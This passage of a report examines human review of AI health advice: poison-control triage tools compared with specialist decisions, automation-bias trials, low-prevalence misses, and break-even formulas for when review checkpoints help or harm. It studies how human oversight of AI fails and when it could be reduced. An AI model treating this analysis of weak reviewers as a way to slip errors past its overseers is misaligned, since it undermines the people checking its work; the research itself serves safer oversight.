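America's Poison Centers has its own online tool, PoisonHelp, which also follows rules written by experts. Chary, Reid and Litovitz compared both tools with the advice specialists at one poison centre had given in 800 real cases. They presented the study, *How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree with a Poison Control Call*, at a medical toxicology meeting in Boston in March 2026. Toxicologists entered each case into both tools. The specialists had sent 740 of the patients home or kept them there, and had sent 60 to hospital.

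| Tool's advice | Specialist advised home (740) | Specialist advised hospital (60) |
|---|---|---|
| webPOISONCONTROL: stay at home | 496 | 3 |
| webPOISONCONTROL: go to an emergency department | 9 | 5 |
| webPOISONCONTROL: ring a specialist | 235 | 52 |
| PoisonHelp: stay at home | 137 | 1 |
| PoisonHelp: ring a specialist | 603 | 59 |

webPOISONCONTROL passed 287 cases (36%) to a specialist, including 52 of the 60 hospital cases, and sent another five of the 60 straight to hospital. If it had picked 36% of cases at random, it would have passed on only about 22 of the 60, so its rules are good at finding the cases that need a person. PoisonHelp passed on 662 cases (83%), including 59 of the 60. A random 83% would have included about 50.

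The main reason for the difference is probably the information each tool collects. webPOISONCONTROL collects the amount, the patient's weight and specific symptoms, whereas PoisonHelp collects none of these. If a tool doesn't record how many tablets a child swallowed, it can safely keep her at home only if the substance is harmless in almost any amount. PoisonHelp also has no option to send anyone directly to hospital. A service that wants to escalate fewer cases could start by asking better questions, before changing any rule about which answers are too risky to release.

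PoisonHelp was more cautious than webPOISONCONTROL and sent 375 more people to a specialist, but of the patients whom the specialists had sent to hospital, it kept only two fewer at home. At 10.8 minutes each, the average call length in the RAND survey, those 375 calls would take about 67 hours. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much danger those two patients were in.

Chary and colleagues judged that these patients were in little danger. Of the three hospital cases that webPOISONCONTROL would have kept at home, they concluded that specialists had over-triaged two and that the third, a psychiatric evaluation, was not urgent. The one hospital case that PoisonHelp would have kept at home was a toddler who had swallowed an object. An X-ray showed it in the lower abdomen, and the hospital sent the child home. This case is less reassuring, because an object stuck higher up could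 have been dangerous and it took the hospital visit to rule that out.

Chary and Litovitz are not neutral judges of these cases. Chary's contact address is at the National Capital Poison Center, which owns webPOISONCONTROL and lists the comparison on its *Our research* page. Litovitz was the contact for the 2016 evaluation, whose authors the centre supported. The poster names no outside reviewer for the judgements about the three cases. The counts in the table depend much less on the team's opinion. Even if all three cases were real misses, the tool would have kept 5% of the 60 hospital cases at home, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

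Chary and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. webPOISONCONTROL scored 0.22 against the specialists and PoisonHelp 0.03. These scores make both tools look worse than they are, because kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. In nearly all the disagreements, including 603 of the 604 for PoisonHelp, the tool passed the case on and the specialist then left the patient at home. Evaluations of an escalation rule should report needless calls separately from dangerous cases that the rule failed to pass on.

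The 800 cases were also easier than a public service's workload. The researchers screened 1,274 cases and excluded 474, including 135 involving self-harm, 96 with more than one substance, seven pregnant patients and 152 people already on their way to hospital. Many of these exclusions match the conditions that webPOISONCONTROL originally asked users to confirm, but users can confirm them falsely. For example, a teenager who has taken an overdose on purpose may say it was an accident, and the program would then treat the case as low-risk. The comparison could not test how often users give false confirmations.

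It also did not test how well the public can use the tools. A toxicologist knows that products with similar names can contain different ingredients, and is unlikely to confuse milligrams with millilitres. Rule-based tools ask for each fact in turn, so they should miss fewer facts than the chatbots in the Oxford trial did, but a frightened parent will still make mistakes that a toxicologist would not.

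Finally, the specialists' advice can be wrong. webPOISONCONTROL sent nine people to hospital whom the specialists had left at home, including two adults who had taken opioids and had no access to naloxone, the drug that reverses an opioid overdose. The tool may have been right about some of them. If the tool and a specialist both wrongly kept a patient at home, the table counts the case as agreement. To find such errors, the researchers would need to know what later happened to the 496 people whom both kept at home.

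### Chatbots and poisoning questions

Poison centres tell the public not to rely on chatbots. America's Poison Centers' *AI Medical Diagnosis* warns that a chatbot's sources may be inaccurate or out of date, while experts write and update PoisonHelp's recommendations. In Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns*, Craig Smollin, a medical director at the system, says chatbots can explain what a substance is but "can't safely evaluate an exposure", because the risk depends on age, weight, dose, timing and the exact product. Drummond's *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control* adds that chatbots don't reliably ask whether the patient is a child or an adult.

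The last complaint is consistent with other tests of medical chatbots, which found that they left out questions. Smollin's complaint goes too far as a general rule, since webPOISONCONTROL evaluates exposures from those same five facts. A chatbot could ask for them too, and researchers can measure whether it does so every time. The centres also have an interest in the matter. Metz and colleagues report that information requests to the centres have fallen sharply since 2011, possibly because people look online instead, and that the centres' inflation-adjusted funding has fallen.

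According to Rutgers Health, a 32-year-old pregnant woman who had taken her husband's antidepressant by mistake asked an AI platform what to do. It told her to ring the Poison Help line, as an escalation rule should, and specialists there considered the medicine and the stage of her pregnancy. This is encouraging, but poison centres rarely hear from people whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured.

Direct tests of chatbots on poisoning are small, and those with clear results used old models. Altundağ, Korkut and colleagues, in *Assessing the Performance of ChatGPT in Medical Toxicology Through Simulated Case Scenarios*, gave ChatGPT-4o a pass in nine of ten simulated cases and rated the tenth "improvable". West, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management*, included an opioid overdose among five first-aid scenarios,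 and both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks for triage. Newer models would presumably do at least as well on such cases. But an opioid overdose described by a clinician is an obvious emergency, and recognising it is little evidence that a chatbot can tell a harmless dose from a dangerous one in a child who seems well.

Other researchers have tested different skills. Nogué-Xarau, Ríos-Guillermo and Amigó-Tadin (2026), in *Toxicology questions in Spanish medical licensing exams (MIR)*, gave seven chatbots exam questions, which supply the relevant facts. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* reports that ChatGPT's answers were often indistinguishable from those of clinical toxicologists and that raters found them readable, though a readable answer can still contain the wrong dose. *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures*,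 which tested seven models on 25 complex or rare cases, calls their diagnostic performance in toxicology "largely untested".

Researchers could make a better test from the 800 cases by rewriting them in parents' words and giving the patient's weight or the tablet strength only if the chatbot asked. They could also put back the 135 self-harm cases and have some of those patients call the overdose an accident. They could then count how many of the patients who needed hospital the chatbot told to stay at home, and how many of the others it sent to a specialist.

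## When reviewers approve AI errors

Pharmacists, triage nurses and poison specialists miss some errors even when no AI is involved. Reviewing an AI's advice adds a further difficulty, because the clinician starts from a finished answer that is usually right. She may accept it too readily, read it too fast or stop expecting mistakes. If this happens often enough, she ends up approving advice without really checking it.

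### Automation bias

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

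The doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about twice as large.

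The trial had no group without AI, so it compares wrong advice with right advice and can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did have a no-AI baseline, and wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy well below it.

Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect among radiologists. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, 27 of them rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers did best, but their accuracy fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

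Reviewers may not notice when AI misleads them. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment in which automation bias was linked to nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI help. In interviews, all the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. A service therefore won't learn much by asking its reviewers whether they rely too heavily on the AI.

### Drafts that read well

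Approving an AI-written draft takes far less effort than correcting it. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients and sent many of the erroneous ones unedited.

Some drafts are wrong only because they leave out a warning, for example about the patient's kidney disease. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) calls such omissions notoriously hard to deal with, because a busy clinician must look beyond the patient's question and apply her own checklist. The researchers expected clinicians to reject obviously flawed drafts but possibly miss subtle errors in clinical reasoning.

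Careful editing can also use up the time the draft was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study based on 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing an AI's reply than writing their own. If a clinic has booked more patients because it bought the software to save time, it needs its doctors to read the drafts quickly.

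### Rare errors

A better AI makes fewer errors, but reviewers may be more likely to miss each remaining error because people tend to overlook things that appear rarely. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also prone to this "low-prevalence effect".

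Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, so they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. They found no consistent change in people's ability to tell a target from a distractor. Smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, which suggests the pooled estimate is somewhat too large. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers another explanation for the misses, that people's attention drifts when there is seldom anything to find.

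The shift was larger when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues think this feedback keeps reminding people how rare the targets are. A review screen that confirmed each correct approval with a green tick might do the same.

All of this research is about visual search, and reading health advice may be different. But Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which making targets rare was enough on its own to raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%. If the same is true of text, a nurse who stops 90% of errors in a training exercise where half of the answers are wrong might stop only 60% or 70% at work. Qazi's team put errors into half of the cases, so their trial, like the Michigan pill experiment, may overstate how well reviewers would catch errors from an AI that is nearly always right.

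### Second checks that aren't independent

For decades, children's hospitals have had a second nurse check medicines before a child receives them. Westbrook and colleagues tested whether this works in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021). Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses nearly always did one. But only 36 of these checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second, perhaps by announcing the dose she had worked out.

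Where double-checks were compulsory, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check than without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (uncertainty range: 35% lower to 21% higher). Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking would have done better.

Optional checks had better results. When policy did not require a double-check, nurses chose to do one for 26% of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. They may have asked for a second opinion when something bothered them, or the nurses who ask may be more careful. Either explanation is a reason to be sceptical of a rule that makes everyone check everything.

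A clinician who opens a case and finds the AI's draft is in much the same position as the second nurse. Seeing the AI's answer can give her the shared blind spots that *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns about, even in cases she would have judged correctly alone.

### Time and incentives

Some checkpoints leave the reviewer no time to find errors. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system that the US insurer Cigna uses to refuse payment for certain tests and procedures. An algorithm, much simpler than a chatbot, checks each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts that test or procedure. Claims that don't match go to a company doctor, because many states require a doctor's review before an insurer can reject a claim on medical grounds. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." According to internal documents, Cigna's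 doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At three minutes each, it would take 15,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for more than 40 doctors. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared. Opening a file made a doctor fall behind, and doctors would probably never hear about the wrong denials they approved, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

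Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. The documents do not show how many of the denials were wrong, but at least one was. An outside reviewer overturned Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 vitamin D test, seven months after the patient had it.

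Even when nobody sets a quota, accepting an AI's verdict can also be easier and safer for a reviewer than overriding it. In *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) imagine a specialist reviewing a thyroid scan. The AI flags probable cancer, but she sees a harmless cyst. If she accepts the AI's verdict, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

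### The argument that review is symbolic

In the BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues use this case to argue against relying on clinicians as the final safeguard. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this assumes clinicians already short of time can care for patients while reliably correcting a system whose workings they can't see, and that it moves responsibility for the AI's safety from its developers to doctors.

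*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, goes further and calls human review more "symbolic reassurance" than protection. It agrees that clinicians lack the time and freedom to question AI output, and adds that AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale. It also argues that a single reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, will miss harms to people disadvantaged in several ways at once.

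Even an excellent reviewer can miss inequity. If an AI under-triages older women with chest pain slightly more often than other patients, each answer may look defensible, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of cases. Abulibdeh and colleagues want communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and use those systems.

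W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, draws a different conclusion from similar premises. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price would give clinicians narrow, clearly defined review tasks for now. In the long run, he wants regulators to test whether medical AI is safe with little clinical oversight and to have experts spot-check random samples. This could help places with few clinicians, where continuous review is unrealistic, as Abulibdeh and colleagues also point out.

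### When reviewers did catch errors

Human review often fails, as critics say, but "symbolic" is too strong a description of it in general. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words are relatively easy to spot because they often make no sense in context. The paper notes that omissions are harder to find.

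*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers first compared an AI's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 patients had received. The AI did better overall, but not in some kinds of complex case. The researchers then gave complex written cases to 228 critical care doctors. The cases included the AI's advice in one of three forms, except for one case per doctor, which had no advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

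| Advice the doctor saw | Optimal treatment chosen | If the doctor had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single AI recommendation did far better than the AI itself. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a little more or less fluid, and these adjustments were usually better than choices further from the advice. Some said the AI had made them think harder, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me".

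Yet no form of advice produced a statistically significant improvement over no advice. The doctors also showed some automation bias. The share whose choice exactly matched the AI's recommendation rose from 8% without advice to 27% with it, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was bad.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI-assisted diagnosis, clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, and 82% or 85% with AI, depending on when they consulted it. The AI alone scored 87%. The AI helped the clinicians, but there is no sign that they improved on it. Medical Economics reports the broader argument that once an AI is reliably better than doctors at a task, adding a doctor tends to make the results worse. If so, even a sincere and thorough reviewer can do harm by replacing right answers with wrong ones.

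*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors in real clinics were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in that trial, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors noticed.

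### Why high agreement proves little

If an AI's answers are right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them, so a manager can't tell from that approval rate alone whether reviewers are rubber-stamping.

Suppose two nurses review the same 1,000 AI answers, 20 of which are wrong, and each nurse changes 20 answers. The first changes the 20 wrong answers, while the second changes 20 correct ones and approves every error. Both agree with the AI 98% of the time, but the first nurse's catch rate is 100% and the second's is zero.

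Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, note that few edits to an AI draft may mean that the AI is accurate or that nobody looked closely. Frequent disagreement with the AI doesn't prove that the review is good either. They cite a study of AI models that extracted hospital quality data, in which nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and human staff were human errors.

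A more useful measure is how much less often reviewers agree with the AI when it is wrong. In the Dratsch experiment, readers should have rejected the 12 wrong suggestions as readily as they accepted the right ones, but they did not. To measure this, a service needs some cases with known answers, for instance cases where it has deliberately inserted errors.

An extremely short review time can show that a reviewer approved something without checking it, even when the correct answer is unknown. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But a longer review time doesn't show that the check was useful. The nurses' compulsory double-checks took more than six minutes each and had no measurable benefit.

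### Do the proposed remedies work?

An independent first judgement, the obvious remedy for automation bias, failed in its newest trial. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy in the experiment was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally zero. Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they answered. The others answered first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

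Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Even in the first block, the participants did worse than the AI. In the last block, those who judged first got 52% right, about the same as chance, while those who saw the AI's verdict first got 65%. The initial answers of those who judged first had not become less accurate, so they were giving up correct answers for wrong ones. Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

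The last block is an odd test, because a real AI is unlikely to be wrong every time and the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. But judging first did not help in *From Tool to Teammate* either. Clinicians who judged first and then used the AI as a second opinion scored 82% overall, against 85% for those who used it first, a difference that could be due to chance. The second-opinion group did significantly worse on the final diagnosis and next steps.

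In both trials, the clinician could revise her answer after seeing the AI's. A service could instead lock her first answer and send any disagreement to another person. That would stop her from silently abandoning a correct judgement, but it would cost more, and neither trial tested it.

**Showing uncertainty.** A June 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that doctors reasoned better when they saw estimates of the AI's reliability. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. Their diagnostic reasoning scores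 were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors' scores, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9.

The trial tested the average accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The traffic light seems more promising because it marks the cases that need the doctor's attention. A general accuracy figure may even be harmful. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the advertised 96% made their participants doubt themselves instead of the AI. But a traffic light depends on other models detecting the error, and a green light on a wrong answer could make the doctor less careful. In the Michigan pill experiment, showing the AI's confidence increased false alarms.

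Explanations are a less promising way to reveal weak advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises research in which almost every type of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. In the sepsis experiment, doctors who were shown several options did no better than those without AI, and some found the conflicting suggestions frustrating.

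**Requiring a reason.** The evidence on making reviewers justify their decisions is less direct. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which "cognitive forcing", a set of techniques for questioning one's own first impression, failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. The effect probably depends on when reviewers must give a reason. If a reviewer has to write one only when she overrides the AI, as in the thyroid example, she has an incentive to agree because it takes less work. Requiring a reason when she approves high-risk advice would remove that incentive, though she could soon learn to paste in a stock phrase.

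**Limiting workload.** None of these trials varied how many cases a reviewer had to handle, so the evidence for lowering workloads is weaker. Short calls by English triage nurses were more likely to end in potential under-triage, and Cigna's doctors handled claims too fast to review them properly. But extra time does not guarantee a better check. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group later tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay did reduce the shift.

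Of the seven methods, only short bursts in which targets were common and searchers got feedback helped people find more rare targets, but this method also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that scattering known targets among the images was no better than having two people screen the images. A service might try a short practice session with frequent AI errors at the start of a shift, but it should count the false alarms afterwards.

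### Conditions for high and low catch rates

Reviewers did better when:

- the error was visible in the material in front of them, such as a misheard word or a pill that didn't match its picture
- something specific to the case made them look twice, such as a warning light or their own doubt
- they had long experience of the same task
- they could adjust a single clear recommendation, instead of choosing among several.

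They did worse when:

- the error was an omission
- errors were rare, or the AI had been right many times in a row
- they knew the first answer before they checked it, or could drop their own judgement after seeing the AI's
- their employer counted cases cleared and did not count errors found.

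## Calculating whether a checkpoint adds safety

A checkpoint that catches most of the AI's errors can still leave patients worse off. The reviewer also raises false alarms and makes people wait, and if the AI is seldom wrong, these harms can outweigh the benefit of catching its few errors. The calculation below shows how to check whether a checkpoint helps or harms patients overall. Its inputs are invented, so a service would have to replace them with its own measurements.

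### The break-even error rate

Suppose a nurse reviews every answer before an AI health service releases it. The calculation uses six quantities:

- e, the share of answers that are seriously wrong
- d, her catch rate
- f, her false-alarm rate
- H, the average harm she avoids by stopping a serious error
- h, the average harm of a false alarm, such as a needless trip to hospital
- t, the average harm per case from waiting for her.

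H, h and t need a common scale. Let a serious harm count as 100 and a false alarm as 5. Let t be 0.1, which is the right value if waiting causes one serious harm in every 1,000 cases.

For any one answer, the chance that she stops an error is e·d and the chance that she raises a false alarm is (1 − e)·f. Everybody waits. The net benefit per case is therefore:

e·d·H − (1 − e)·f·h − t

Suppose the expert catches 35% of errors and raises false alarms on 2% of correct answers, and the AI is seriously wrong 2% of the time. Her review prevents 0.7 units of harm per case but causes about 0.1 through false alarms and 0.1 through delay. The net benefit is 0.5 units per case, so over 10,000 cases she prevents the equivalent of 50 serious harms.

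Setting the net benefit to zero and solving for e gives the break-even error rate:

e* = (f·h + t) / (d·H + f·h)

Here that is 0.2 / 35.1, or about 0.6%. If fewer than about one answer in 175 is seriously wrong, the review does more harm than good, even if the nurse works for free. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives a similar threshold for medical tests, a probability of disease below which testing does more harm than good.

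The result depends heavily on some of the inputs. If waiting caused a serious harm in one case in 100, the break-even rate would rise to 3.1%. It would rise to 5.6% if only one serious error in ten would have injured anyone, because H would average 10. The reviewer's catch and false-alarm rates can matter less. With the junior pharmacists' rates in Shanghai, 55% and 6%, the break-even rate is 0.7%.

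The formula leaves out the nurse's time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's paper on AI-assisted work, includes that time but leaves out false alarms and harm from delay. Lijo divides the average time needed to find an error by the extra time lost if the error is missed rather than caught and repaired. If finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours, the break-even error rate is about 0.85%, below which checking takes more time than it saves. Counting the nurse's time, false alarms and harm from delay together would give a higher break-even rate than counting only some of them.

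### How a better AI can make review harmful

The table applies the same invented inputs to 10,000 answers from AIs of different quality.

| Share of answers seriously wrong | Harm avoided | Harm from false alarms | Harm from delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17,500 | 950 | 1,000 | 15,550 |
| 2% | 7,000 | 980 | 1,000 | 5,020 |
| 0.57% | 1,995 | 994 | 1,000 | about 0 |
| 0.2% | 700 | 998 | 1,000 | −1,298 |

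As the AI improves, the nurse has fewer errors to stop, but she makes as many people wait and raises slightly more false alarms. At an error rate of 0.2%, she stops seven of the 20 errors and raises about 200 false alarms. She would have to catch 99.9% of the errors to prevent as much harm as the checkpoint causes.

An AI can fall below the break-even rate without being excellent. If 5% of a service's users had an emergency and the AI under-triaged one in ten of those, only 0.5% of its answers would be dangerous under-triage. Reviewing every answer for that error would do slightly more harm than good. But the error rate among emergencies is 10%, so reviewing only the messages that might describe an emergency could still be well worthwhile.

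A better AI can also raise the break-even rate, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. If the nurse's catch rate fell from 35% to 20%, the break-even rate would rise from 0.6% to 1%. The remaining errors may also be harder to see. In face recognition, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that people's ability to spot false matches varied between algorithms of similar accuracy. It warns that stricter security settings can increase the risk in systems that rely on human review, presumably because the false matches that remain are the most convincing.

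Lijo's model predicts that a reviewer who knows the AI's true error rate will respond to a better AI by checking faster, so the share of answers that go out with an uncaught error will stay the same until the AI is good enough to go unchecked. Lijo has not tested this on people, but did use an AI reviewer to test what happens when a reviewer trusts a drafter too much. When Lijo told the AI reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

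### Reviewing everything or only a fifth

Most services have too few reviewers to read everything carefully. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that the number of outputs multiplied by the review time each needs can't exceed the reviewers' available hours. If there are more outputs than that allows, some get no review or all of them get less time than they need. The paper cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

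Suppose a service has 111 reviewer hours for 10,000 answers, 200 of which are seriously wrong. It can spend 40 seconds on every answer, or 200 seconds on each of the 2,000 that a rule or score flags as risky.

| | Every answer | Flagged fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Time per answer | 40 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Serious errors among them | 200 | 140 |
| Catch rate | 35% | 80% |
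| Errors stopped | 70 | 112 |
| Errors released | 130 | 88 |
| False alarms, at 2% | 196 | 37 |

Selective review does better here because the flagged fifth of answers holds 70% of the errors. A fifth chosen at random would hold 40 of the 200 errors, and at an 80% catch rate the reviewer would stop only 32. To stop more than 70, she needs to see more than 87.5 errors, or about 44% of the total. Spending longer on fewer answers therefore stops fewer errors unless the flagged answers contain at least that share.

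If the service also counts false alarms and delay, the flag can catch somewhat fewer errors and still justify selective review, because four-fifths of users no longer wait. With the same harm values as before, selective review becomes the better option once the flag catches about 34% of the errors.

The 80% catch rate is an assumption too. In Lijo's model, each additional period of checking of the same length finds the same share of the remaining errors. If 40 seconds of checking misses 65% of errors, then 200 seconds misses 0.65 to the fifth power, or 12%, for a catch rate of 88%. Real reviewers may gain much less from extra time. If the longer review caught only 50% of the flagged errors, it would stop 70, the same as the quick look at everything.

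The 8,000 unflagged answers contain 60 errors, a rate of 0.75%. That is slightly above the break-even rate, so checking each one for 40 seconds would yield a net benefit of about 500 units. This would take another 89 hours, whereas the 111 hours spent on the flagged answers yield a net benefit of about 10,800 units.

### How many errors a flag captures

Some AI models report a probability with each answer, which a service could use to flag answers for review. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 "decision models", which choose from a list of options and give a probability for each, on 1,273 questions from US medical exams. The paper's published counts show how many answers fell below 90% confidence and how many of the errors were among them. The last column estimates the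 errors a reviewer would stop if she had an average of 40 seconds for every answer, spent all of that time on the flagged ones, and caught errors at the rate given by Lijo's curve. If she spread the same time over every answer, she would stop 35%.

| Model | Answers flagged | Share of all errors among them | Share of all errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 31% | 90% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 23% | 81% | 69% |
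| Mercury Decide | 18% | 59% | 54% |
| Solar Decide | 20% | 50% | 44% |

All four flags pass the test, but they leave very different risks, so a service can't copy a threshold from one model to another. Among the answers with at least 90% confidence, JEV was wrong 1.7% of the time and Solar Decide 10.8%, although both models gave these answers an average probability of about 98%.

The probabilities also varied when the researchers repeated the questions. JEV chose the same option all three times for 98% of the questions, but gave it the same probability each time for only 45%. Most changes were small, but Freyer and colleagues point out that an answer at 89% one day and 91% the next would go to a reviewer only the first time.

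Sometimes using a better model prevents more errors than adding a checkpoint. GPT-6.1 Sol, a conventional language model, got 40 of the questions wrong without any review. JEV got 149 wrong, and the review in the table would still leave about 49 of those errors.

Exam questions supply all the facts and a list of possible answers, so flags will probably work less well on real advice. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) tested a flag on clinicians' free-text notes, and the 27.7% of cases flagged for review contained 60.4% of the errors. Fixed rules, such as webPOISONCONTROL's, can also flag cases. In the 800-case comparison, those rules sent most of the hospital cases to a specialist.

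Other flags, such as low stated confidence, would fail badly. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found almost no correlation between chatbots' stated confidence and their accuracy. The chatbots stated 88% of their worst errors with high confidence. If a flag caught only the other 12%, the reviewer in the 10,000-answer example would stop 19 errors instead of 70. The study tested old models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better.

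The errors that a flag misses may also be the most harmful. In the example, the 60 unflagged errors reach patients without review. A quick look at every answer would have stopped 21 of them. If each unflagged error did three times as much harm as a flagged one, the two methods would prevent the same amount of harm.

### When the reviewer and the AI make the same mistakes

An average catch rate can hide a type of error that the reviewer rarely catches. Suppose 100 of the AI's 200 errors are plain mistakes, such as a wrong dose, and the nurse catches 60% of them. The other 100 involve unusual symptoms that mislead both the AI and the nurse, and she catches 10% of those. Her overall catch rate is 35%.

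Suppose a new version of the AI makes none of the plain mistakes, which halves the error rate to 1%. The nurse works as before, but she catches only 10% of the remaining errors, so the break-even rate rises from 0.6% to 2%. The error rate is now below break-even, so the review has become harmful.

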